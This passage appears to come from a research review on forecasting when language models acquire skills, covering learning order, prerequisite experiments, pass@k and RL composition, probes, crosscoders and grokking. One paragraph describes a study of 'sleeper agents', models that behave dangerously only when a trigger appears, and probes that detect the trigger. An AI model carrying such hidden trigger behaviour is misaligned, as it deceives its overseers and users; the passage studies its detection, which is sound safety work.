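Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, compared the order in which models with different random seeds learned separate skills. They trained 48 small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and ran 96 grammar and meaning tests every 100 steps. A model passes a test item if it gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a matching incorrect one. All 48 models ended above chance on 64 of the tests. The order in which the models learned these 64 had an average correlation of 0.74 between runs.

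Evanson and colleagues defined a skill's learning time as when a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy on it, the kind of relative threshold that reduced agreement so much in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. It probably worked better here because the 48 models had the same size, architecture and training text, and so reached similar final scores. It still produced some strange results. Subject-verb agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned, while handling long-distance questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suggest that when final accuracy is low, random variation can push a model past the threshold too early.

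They then compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months, using recordings linguists had made of the children's speech at home. The children first used simple sentences, then questions with words such as "what", and later relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". Tests of the corresponding structures showed that 46 of the 48 models learned them in the same order. If the order were random, about eight would have matched.

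This match is based on only three skills, and the models may not have learned all three. Each test checks whether the verb agrees with its subject, and a model can often pass by matching the verb to the nearest noun. That shortcut fails in a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets is missing". On relative clauses where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models did no better than chance. The children were also tested differently, because they had to produce the structures themselves.

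The models also improved at most skills in parallel. In the early, middle and late groups, 95% of tests showed gains within the first 300 steps. If the early skills were strict prerequisites for the late ones, scores on the late skills should have stayed flat until the early skills were in place. Some of the initial gains may have come from shortcuts, but skills can appear in a consistent order without one having to be in place before another starts to improve.

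### Why order does not show dependence

A model may learn one skill before another, such as addition before algebra, just because the first is easier or more common in the training text. Models learn to change the case of letters before they learn to translate, for example, although translating a word doesn't require knowing how to capitalise it.

A composite skill also tends to pass a fixed threshold later than its components for arithmetical reasons. If a model gets each of two components right 85% of the time, with independent errors, it will get both right only 72% of the time. Both components have then passed an 80% threshold, but the composite will not pass it until each component reaches about 89%. The components would therefore appear first even if the model learned everything at the same rate and learning one skill did not help with another.

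An inversion, where a model passes a composite test before a component test, doesn't show whether the model uses the component skill. The component test may be harder than the skill itself, as with first letters. Or the model may do the composite task directly, going from "hola" to "HELLO" without first working out "hello". *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites work by Khandelwal and Pavlick that found both direct and step-by-step processing of composite tasks, and it presents its own dependencies as features of the task design, not as claims about a model's internal processing.

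Outside such artificial tasks, researchers may have to guess which skills are prerequisites. Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, drew more than 1,300 skills from early-years and primary school curricula and had a language model predict which ones depend on which. Most of the links run from earlier school stages to later ones, as expected, but some are wrong, such as one that makes a science skill depend on an English skill from the following stage. A developer who used such a list to choose which prerequisites to track could track the wrong skills.

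Having the component skills doesn't guarantee the composite skill either. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models had to apply two text-editing skills in a single response. Across thirty pairs of skills, a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs showed the earlier edit 71.5% of the time but the later one only 10.1% of the time. Yet five of the six skills worked at least 99.9% of the time when the model started from the correct intermediate text. A 0.5-billion-parameter model applied the later edit more often, at 21.7%. Even when every component works almost perfectly, a developer may not know when or whether the composite will appear.

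## Training experiments that add or remove prerequisites

The order in which a model learns skills can't show whether one depends on another, so researchers have to change the training to find out. They can train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises skill A, and compare how quickly each learns skill B. Michaud and colleagues did this with odd-or-even tasks, and none of the 40 networks trained without the component tasks learned the composite task. Results from language models are more mixed.

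### Measuring whether one skill helps with another

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) used this comparison to define a prerequisite. Skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an equal mix of A and B needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. A model has learned B once its loss on new examples of B falls to a set level. The test is demanding because the examples of A count towards the total. If a model needs 10,000 examples to learn B from B alone, A qualifies only if 5,000 examples of each skill are also enough.

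In one experiment, a model got better at writing questions in Spanish when its training also included possible prerequisites. One model trained only on writing Spanish questions. Another trained for the same number of steps, split equally among four tasks: writing questions in Spanish, writing them in English, answering them in Spanish, and answering them in English. The second model's loss on writing Spanish questions was 4.1% lower, although it had seen only a quarter as many examples of that task.

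A prerequisite in this sense helps a model learn another skill, but it is not always necessary and need not be simpler than that skill. In three-digit addition, a model learned to produce the ones digit in 32% fewer training steps when it also practised the tens digit. The ones digit can be worked out without the tens column, so a person listing prerequisites by thinking about the task would have missed this link.

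To map the links among many skills, Chen and colleagues train one model on each skill and one on each pair, all for the same number of steps. If the model trained on A and B ends with a lower loss on B than the model trained on B alone, they draw an arrow from A to B. This takes 276 training runs for 23 skills, and would take 4,186 for the 91 tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. Researchers can cut the 4,186 runs to 91 by training one model on each skill and drawing an arrow from that skill to every other skill whose loss falls. But this shows only whether training on A helps with B at all, not whether it helps as much as training on B would. Researchers can also estimate the arrows with a small model and use them to choose training data for a larger one.

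The graph depends heavily on how the researchers divide up the data.

| Dataset | What counts as one skill | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions and responses) | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions (a large set of language tasks) | Category of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law (legal text) | Source of the text | 3.9% |

A developer couldn't use a nearly complete or nearly empty graph to decide which skill to watch for signs of another. In a nearly complete graph, practice in any group helps with every other, as also happens when the groups are random, while in a nearly empty one it does little for the rest. Even at 42.7%, the average skill has arrows from more than two-fifths of the others, so seeing the model acquire one of them would be little help in predicting when it will acquire the skill itself. The arrows are also based on changes in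 loss, and lowering the loss by a few percent may not change whether the model can do the task.

### Counting rare successes with pass@k

More recent experiments test whether a model that has the component skills can learn to combine them through RL. Many use GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and a program scores them. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem, so RL needs the model to succeed at least occasionally from the start.

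Researchers look for occasional successes with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@64 of 47%. Testers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n would include a correct one:

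pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. When n and k are equal, pass@k is just the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k helps show what RL has changed. If only pass@1 rises, RL has probably made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. If pass@k rises too, the model is solving problems it almost never solved before.

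### Two operations on a string of digits

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) controlled which parts of a composite skill each model had practised. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each composite problem is a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. For example, applying F and then G to 12345 gives 53451. A program checks every intermediate string as well as the answer.

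Qu made six checkpoints from each of three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qu trained some checkpoints only on F and others on F and G separately, then trained some of each kind on 100 or 300 worked composite problems. Before RL, Qu sampled 64 attempts from every checkpoint at each of 150 new composite problems. Every checkpoint then went through the same 150 GRPO updates, repeated with three random seeds. This RL training rewarded an attempt only if every step was right.

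The table gives results for Qwen3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, in that order. All the checkpoints scored at least 95% on F alone.

| Training before RL | G alone | Composite pass@64 before RL | Composite pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| F, then 100 composites | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| F, then 300 composites | 0 / 0 / 1% | 3 / 2 / 9% | 17 / 23 / 40% |
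| F and G | 100 / 100 / 100% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 48 / 0% |
| F and G, then 100 composites | 100 / 100 / 100% | 18 / 63 / 7% | 45 / 98 / 31% |
| F and G, then 300 composites | 100 / 100 / 100% | 89 / 99 / 53% | 99 / 99 / 87% |

Mastery of the component skills does not show that a model is close to learning to combine them. The three models that had practised F and G separately performed both perfectly, but none solved any composite problems in 9,600 attempts. After RL, Gemma solved 48% of the composite problems and the two Qwen models still solved none, although the tests before RL had not distinguished Gemma from the others.

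Qu later looked for the cause in Gemma's training records. Before RL, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, an RL run with 500 attempts per update would produce only three or four successes in 150 updates, so whether RL starts to improve the model may depend partly on luck. Qu reports this check only for Gemma, so the Qwen models may have had slightly fewer successes or none.

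A model that fails a test of a prerequisite may also be close to learning the composite skill. The checkpoints that learned F and then saw 300 composites almost always failed G on its own, yet they used it correctly in some composite solutions. RL then raised their composite success from below 1% to between 17% and 40%, and testing G alone would have given no warning of this. They had been trained on G only as a step in a longer sequence, and apparently couldn't recognise it in a question that asked for nothing else.

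The parts still matter despite these two lessons. After the same 300 composite examples and before any RL, the checkpoints that had also practised G succeeded on 19% to 96% of composite attempts, compared with at most 0.5% for those that hadn't. Practice at a component can therefore greatly reduce the number of composite examples a model needs, much as Chen and colleagues' definition requires. Qu did not train a checkpoint on F and an unrelated operation, so extra practice of any kind might have helped as much as G did.

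Qu ran the experiment to test a proposal that a model's response to RL depends on which of three states it starts in. In the first, a model already produces some complete solutions, and RL makes them more frequent. In the second, it has the parts but rarely or never combines them, so it may need worked examples of the combination before RL can help. In the third, it lacks some of the parts and has to learn those too. Qu determines a model's state from its pass@k on the full task and its accuracy on each part alone. To check further for the second state, a tester can give the model the opening steps of a correct solution and measure how often it completes the rest. If it finishes easily with that help, it can carry out the operations but has trouble sequencing them.

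Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that testing the parts improves on predictions from the composite success rate alone. The models are also small, and few real tasks divide into two operations that a program can check.

### When RL can build a combination by itself

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much help RL needs. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions, then used RL to teach combinations that the earlier training had left out. The models learned to combine functions in ways they had not practised. This ability carried over to a different task without RL on that task's combinations, as long as the model already had the task's basic skills. Training on the same data by next-token prediction did not produce this transfer.

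Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got the opposite result with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their problems use an unfamiliar number system in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems, the model has to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it is given the result and has to find the starting number. A composite problem chains these together, with each answer feeding into the next part. When the supervised training included chains of two parts, the model learned to solve chains of three to five during RL. When it included only single problems, RL did not improve performance, even though the model had all the component skills.

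*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After RL on individual skills, models often scored above 69% on those skills, but in nearly all cases they could not solve problems that required two of them together. Training on composite tasks seems to work better. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that it also improves the individual skills, whereas training on individual skills may not be enough for the composite tasks.

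Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the models' earlier training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that Yuan and colleagues began with a large pretrained model, whose training data may already have included similar combinations. To avoid this problem, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on puzzles in which fixed rules shorten a string. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" shortens to "bc" and then to "a". The model had only 256 tokens for each solution, too few to finish the harder puzzles one rule at a time. To solve those, it had to merge steps, such as by going straight from "bae" to "a", and its pretraining data contained no merged steps.

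Before RL, the model solved none of the puzzles in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each, but after RL it solved some of them within 16. The researchers got a similar result when they asked Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits under a token limit. It rarely solved the circuits that needed merged steps before RL, even in 1,024 attempts, but afterward it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts.

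So a model that never succeeds at a hard task may still learn it through RL. In the string experiment, 60% of the RL puzzles were short enough to solve one rule at a time, and the model already solved half of such puzzles in 64 attempts. It could earn rewards on these and then move on to harder ones. Every problem in Qu's RL training required both F and G, so the two Qwen models had no easier problems to start with. This difference may explain why success rose above zero in the string experiment but mostly did not in Qu's.

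In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, then varied the difficulty of the RL problems. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. RL on problems within the pretraining range or far beyond it did not produce these gains. On problems the models had already mastered, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128.

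### Removing a component from pretraining

The same researchers also tested what happens when pretraining leaves out a component. They wrote problems with the same arithmetic in two settings, such as a zoo and a school. Pretraining covered one setting fully but included only the simplest problems, those with two operations, from the other. They varied the number of these simple problems, then gave every model the same RL on both settings.

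When simple problems from the rarer setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to reason in that setting. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the model had never seen a hard problem in that setting before RL.

Removing nearly all the basic material blocked the composite skill, but leaving out only the advanced material did not. A developer who filters training data to prevent a dangerous skill may therefore need to remove most of the basic material it builds on. The 1% figure probably won't carry over to other models, because these models trained on only 10 billion tokens, which is 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. If the absolute amount matters more than the share, a much smaller fraction could be enough in a large model.

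How a component is arranged in the training data can matter as much as how often it appears. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets with about the same share of string-shortening steps. These steps more often came one after another in the first dataset, and were more scattered among string-lengthening steps in the second. RL did not produce the same growth in merged steps in the model pretrained on the second dataset. A forecast based only on how often the component appears would have been the same for both models.

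Midtraining, a stage between pretraining and RL, can also change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that, with total compute held fixed, midtraining on problems slightly beyond the pretraining range followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the compute for midtraining and a little for RL gave the highest pass@1 on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while more RL worked better on the hardest problems. Midtraining can therefore make even a thorough test at the end of pretraining out of date before RL begins.

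### Which combinations RL teaches first

If RL teaches combinations of skills in a predictable order, learning the easier ones could be an early sign that a model will learn the harder ones. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) looked for such an order in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. They sorted the solutions by pattern, such as A/B + C, and made the patterns about equally common in the training puzzles so that frequency alone would not determine the order.

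The models first mastered balanced patterns, which split the four numbers into two pairs, as in (A + B)/(C + D). Patterns with three numbers on one side of the last operation took longer. The hardest were those like A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write "A divided by" before working out the three-number part. When the last operation in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer was division, the answer was right 88% of the time for balanced patterns, 77% when the three-number part came first and 61% when it came last. The 7-billion-parameter model's results were closer together, at 91%, 83% and 80%.

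This order may not apply to other training methods. When Park and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions instead, it learned the patterns in a different order. A developer who switches from supervised training to RL would therefore need to recheck which skills come first, even if the task stays the same.

They also removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the RL puzzles. The model still learned these patterns, and it learned the three-number version before the longer ones. Before RL, it could already write expressions in these forms but very rarely used them in puzzles that called for them, so RL seems to have taught it when to use them.

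The most useful finding for early warning is that models first produced a pattern well before they could use it reliably, which Park and colleagues define as getting at least 80% of their answers in that pattern right. On five-number puzzles, which were not in the training data, the models soon produced most patterns at least once, but reliable use lagged far behind. A developer who logged the first appearance of each kind of solution during RL would have had some warning, but would have needed a way to sort solutions by type, which is easy for arithmetic expressions and much harder for computer exploits.

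### What a pretraining checkpoint says about the model after RL

RL normally comes after pretraining, so its effect on early checkpoints is usually unknown. To measure it, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL separately to checkpoints from throughout the run. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems on the first attempt. After RL on similar problems, it solved about 18%. Prompting alone therefore failed to reveal most of what the checkpoint could soon learn.

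However, RL on these early checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, worked with some random seeds and failed with others. At 4 billion tokens, a successful run and a failed one had nearly identical reward curves on the training problems, but their scores on new problems diverged. A single failed RL run on an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model can't learn the skill at that point.

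RL worked less well on MATH, a set of competition problems, than on GSM8K. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining greatly increased the gain from RL, whereas increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised scores before RL but barely changed the gain. The original pretraining data was already about 20% mathematics, much more than usual, so models trained on ordinary web text might not respond to RL so early.

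Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally scored higher afterwards. A similar relationship holds for pretraining loss. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. They fitted the score after RL as

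R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the computing spent on RL and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL computing adds g to the score, and g is larger for models that have trained on more tokens. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL was −0.93 at the lowest level of RL computing and −0.99 at the highest. Loss predicted the scores before RL less well. The same pattern appeared across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model.

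A checkpoint's loss can give a good estimate of its average score after a known amount of RL in the same domain. But the average score over chess puzzles doesn't show which kinds the model will learn. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had been very unlikely and sometimes reinforced a wrong one.

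An average score before RL can rank models in a different order from their scores after RL. In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model to solve problems only by working forwards and another to choose at random between working forwards and backwards. On longer problems, the forwards-only model scored 57% before RL and 58% after, while the mixed model rose from 47% to 96%. The mixed model already had a good method both for problems suited to working forwards and for those suited to working backwards, and RL taught it which method to use. Testing each kind of problem with many attempts would have been more informative than the average.

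For a particular dangerous skill, the best evidence from a checkpoint is therefore its success rate on the complete task over many attempts. Even rare successes give RL something to amplify. Failure is much harder to interpret, because at the success rate estimated for Gemma, a tester would need about 64,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That many attempts is practical for five-digit strings, but not for a hacking task that takes an agent several hours. The test should also include easier versions of the task, because RL can start from success on those.

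Applying RL to the checkpoint is a more direct test, related to the use of fine-tuning to forecast skills, but it takes a lot of computing. One RL run on Bansal and colleagues' small model took several days, about as long as pretraining, and early checkpoints need several runs because the result can depend on the seed. A developer could run this test at only a few points in training, and would have to repeat it if the later RL used different problems or much more computing.

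## Reading a model's internal state across checkpoints

Running RL on a checkpoint can reveal what the model could soon learn, but it can take days. Researchers can also examine the activations a checkpoint produces as it processes text. This usually takes much less compute, and it might reveal a skill that is still forming, before any test score changes.

### Training a probe at every checkpoint

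The oldest method uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could use a probe to study when a model starts to represent whether a noun is singular or plural.

1. The researcher freezes a checkpoint, so that its parameters can't change during the experiment.
2. They run it on sentences whose nouns people have labelled, and record the activations at one layer for each noun.
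3. They train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, calculates w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It predicts "plural" if the result is above zero.
4. They test the classifier on nouns from sentences it hasn't seen.
5. They repeat the process at the next checkpoint with a new classifier.

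The last step needs a new probe because the direction that encodes the same information in a model's activations can change during training. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. A developer who reused an old probe could mistake a change in direction for a loss of information.

### What became readable first in ALBERT and RoBERTa

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT for a million steps, which took eight days and cost about $700. ALBERT is a compact variant of Google's BERT, and both learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers trained linear probes for two kinds of syntax (parts of speech and types of phrase) and two kinds of meaning (which expressions refer to the same thing, and who did what to whom).

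All four kinds of information became readable early and at about the same time. The two syntax scores rose steeply in the first 100,000 steps and then levelled off. The score for who did what to whom peaked at around 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. ALBERT was still getting better at filling in words at that point, so a falling probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is getting worse.

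*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. Linear probes for grammatical information made 97% of their total improvement in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of the training to reach 97% of its best score. It never learned many of the reasoning tasks, and did no better than guessing when it had to say which of two objects is larger, for example. The model learned skills in much the same order when the researchers changed the subject matter and amount of the training text.

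Only the grammatical results came from reading activations. For facts, both teams gave the model sentences with a missing word, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. ALBERT's scores on some types of fact went up and down during training, and the final checkpoint was not always the best. The studies therefore show that grammar could be read from the activations early and that correct answers about facts came later, but not whether the activations already contained the factual information before the model could answer. The poor reasoning results also come from a small model of the time, so they are weak evidence about when a current model learns to reason.

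### Readable information that the model may not use

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information to produce its answers. The probe might rely on something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. The information might also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A large enough classifier might even learn to compute the property from activations that don't clearly represent it.

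Control tasks address the last problem. Hewitt and Liang, whose method Barez and colleagues describe, replace the real labels with random ones, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. They then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 94% and 60%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 34 points, compared with 17 for the large probe, so it provides better evidence that the model represents the property, despite its lower accuracy.

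When comparing checkpoints, the difference between their scores matters more than the absolute score. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) argues that if researchers use classifiers of the same capacity on activations of the same size, a difference in scores reflects a difference in the activations. That condition holds for checkpoints of one model, so a rising probe score is fairly good evidence that information is becoming easier to read, though it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

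To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In amnesic probing, they remove the direction that the probe reads:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

If h is (3, 4) and the probe uses only the first number, so that w is (1, 0), removing the component that the probe uses leaves (0, 4). The researchers then measure how much worse the model does at its task. A large drop suggests that the model was using the information, provided that the edit didn't damage anything else. No drop is harder to interpret, since the model might store a second copy of the information elsewhere. Activation patching instead replaces the component with the corresponding one from a different input. If the activations for "the dog" are given the plural component from "the dogs" and the model then assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", that component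 is enough to change its answer.

Information that probes can read from a model may not affect its behaviour. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used RL to teach small language models noughts and crosses, and examined checkpoints every 300 steps. Probes perfectly distinguished legal boards from boards that can't occur in a real game at every layer, yet the models played on the impossible boards as if they were legal. The training never gave the models a reason to treat impossible boards differently, which weakens this evidence.

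Nagar and Tan's findings on RL matter more for early warning. Before RL, models forced into the required answer format chose the best move 0.4% to 8% of the time, and RL raised this to between 27% and 76%. But they conclude that RL changed which information about the game dominated the activations, without adding or removing any. The stage of the game, for example, became much more prominent in the middle layers of their best model. A developer who used probes only to check whether the information was present would have missed a large gain in skill.

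A probe can give useful warning of a skill without showing how the skill works. Barez and colleagues describe a study of "sleeper agents", models that behave dangerously only when their input contains a trigger. Simple probes distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, even though the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the dangerous behaviour. A probe could similarly warn that a skill is about to appear if the probe's score reliably rose beforehand. But the study tested finished models, and showing that a probe is reliable over the course of training would require evidence from many training runs.

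### Matching features between checkpoints

Probes can find only what researchers have chosen to look for, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to find information they haven't specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder represents each set of activations as the sum of a few features, chosen from thousands of possible ones. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the text that activates it most strongly. One feature might respond to plural nouns, for example. But autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce separate lists of features, with no indication of which ones correspond.

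A sparse crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints. It reads the activations that every checkpoint produces for the same token and converts them into a single set of feature strengths:

f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b).

Here a_c is the activations at checkpoint c, E_c is a matrix of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. A second matrix for each checkpoint, D_c, then tries to reconstruct that checkpoint's activations from the shared strengths:

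a_c ≈ D_c f + b_c.

Each column of D_c is the direction that one feature takes at checkpoint c. The training loss penalises the reconstruction error and also each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its column. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct an early checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column there almost to zero. Researchers can therefore follow the length of a feature's column across checkpoints to see when the feature forms and whether it fades.

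In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. They compared two or three checkpoints at a time from 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, picking points where accuracy or activations had changed sharply. Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90%.

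They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer. For a sentence beginning "the dogs", they compared the probabilities of the wrong and right verbs:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right).

The feature's indirect effect is the amount by which m rises when its strength is set to zero. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, m is −1.1. If setting a plural feature's strength to zero makes both probabilities 0.4, m rises to 0, so the feature's effect is 1.1. The measure used to compare checkpoints is the feature's share, which is the size of its effect at one checkpoint divided by the total over all of them. A feature with effects of 0.1, 1.1 and 0.8 at three checkpoints has shares of 5%, 55% and 40%.

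The table gives these shares for five of Pythia's features.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The word "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
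| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early in training, Pythia relied more on features for particular words and word endings, and later more on features for whole grammatical categories. Some of the category features became more important after accuracy had levelled off, so accuracy scores alone could not show that the model was still changing how it did the task. Similarly, BLOOM's accuracy was about the same at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but by the later checkpoint the languages shared many more of their ten most important features, especially languages written in Latin script.

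Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, because switching off every feature in turn would take too long. They acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee causation, although earlier work found that such estimates closely track the results of real interventions. The shares also don't show the direction of an effect, so a feature that makes the model worse can have as large a share as one that helps. With only three checkpoints in each comparison, the method can't date a feature precisely.

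Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked features at much shorter intervals. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features started to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, within the period when Bayazit and colleagues saw agreement improve. Before that, the models were mainly learning simple word statistics.

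If so many features start forming at the same point, a developer can learn little from their appearance about which skill will come next. The later features are more informative, and more complex features tended to peak later. But the correlation between complexity and timing was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the smaller model relied on these features for subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few tens of features disrupted its performance, while keeping only those features largely preserved it. Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Different phrase features then contributed most at different points in training. A developer tracking only one of them could have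 seen its contribution fall and wrongly concluded that the model was losing the skill.

A crosscoder doesn't provide advance warning by itself. It calculates feature strengths from every checkpoint at once, so its description of an early checkpoint depends on later ones. A developer could train one on the checkpoints saved so far and update it during the run, but would have to recognise a half-formed feature without knowing what it will become. The computing time also grows with the number of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to compare three checkpoints at a single layer of a 1-billion-parameter model.

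### Internal changes that came before behaviour

A progress measure is a single number, calculated from a model's internal state, that is designed to show a skill as it forms. It changes continuously while the model develops the mechanism behind the skill. Barez and colleagues review three cases in which this number changed before the skill appeared in the model's behaviour.

The clearest example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In a standard experiment, a small network learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network soon gets all its training sums right by memorising them. Its accuracy on new sums stays near chance for many more training steps and then rises sharply.

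Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network solves new sums once training has finished. It uses trigonometric identities, which turn addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock, nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours is another 150°. Together they make 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. A network can calculate the position of the sum from separate values for each number, because

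cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Once they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints, and they found that it had grown steadily throughout the long plateau. Test accuracy jumped when the mechanism was complete and the network lost the parts it had used for memorising. Someone with this measure could have anticipated the skill while test accuracy was still flat.

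This setting differs from language model training in ways that may matter. The network is trained on a small set of examples many times, with strong weight decay, which continually pushes parameters towards zero. Weight decay favours the general solution because it needs smaller parameters than memorising does. Nobody has shown that the measured delays carry over to a model trained on trillions of tokens, most of them only once.

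In the second case, Angelica Chen and colleagues studied a language model that fills in hidden words. Some of its attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, before its accuracy on a grammar test improved. When the researchers suppressed this pattern during training, the model acquired the grammatical ability later. This is better evidence than the order of the two changes alone, because it shows that the attention pattern affects when the skill appears. But the pattern emerged during a sharp fall in the loss, so a developer watching the loss curve would also have noticed that something was changing.

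In the third case, Zucchet and colleagues tracked how models learn facts. Performance first plateaued for a period that depended on how often different people or things appeared in the training data. During this plateau, the models formed the attention circuits they would later use to recall facts, and rapid learning followed. A developer who saw these circuits form could have predicted that the model was about to become much better at learning facts in general, but not which facts it would learn. This would have been of little use to a developer worried about knowledge of one pathogen.

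### Induction heads and what they wait for

The best-studied mechanism in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a text mentions "Professor Okafor" and the word "Professor" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Professor" and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

The induction head needs help from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At the second "Professor", the induction head has to find a token that came after an earlier "Professor", but the activations for "Okafor" don't initially record what came before it. The previous-token head adds this information to every token, so the induction head can search for one marked as coming after "Professor". A model with a single layer of attention can't normally form this circuit.

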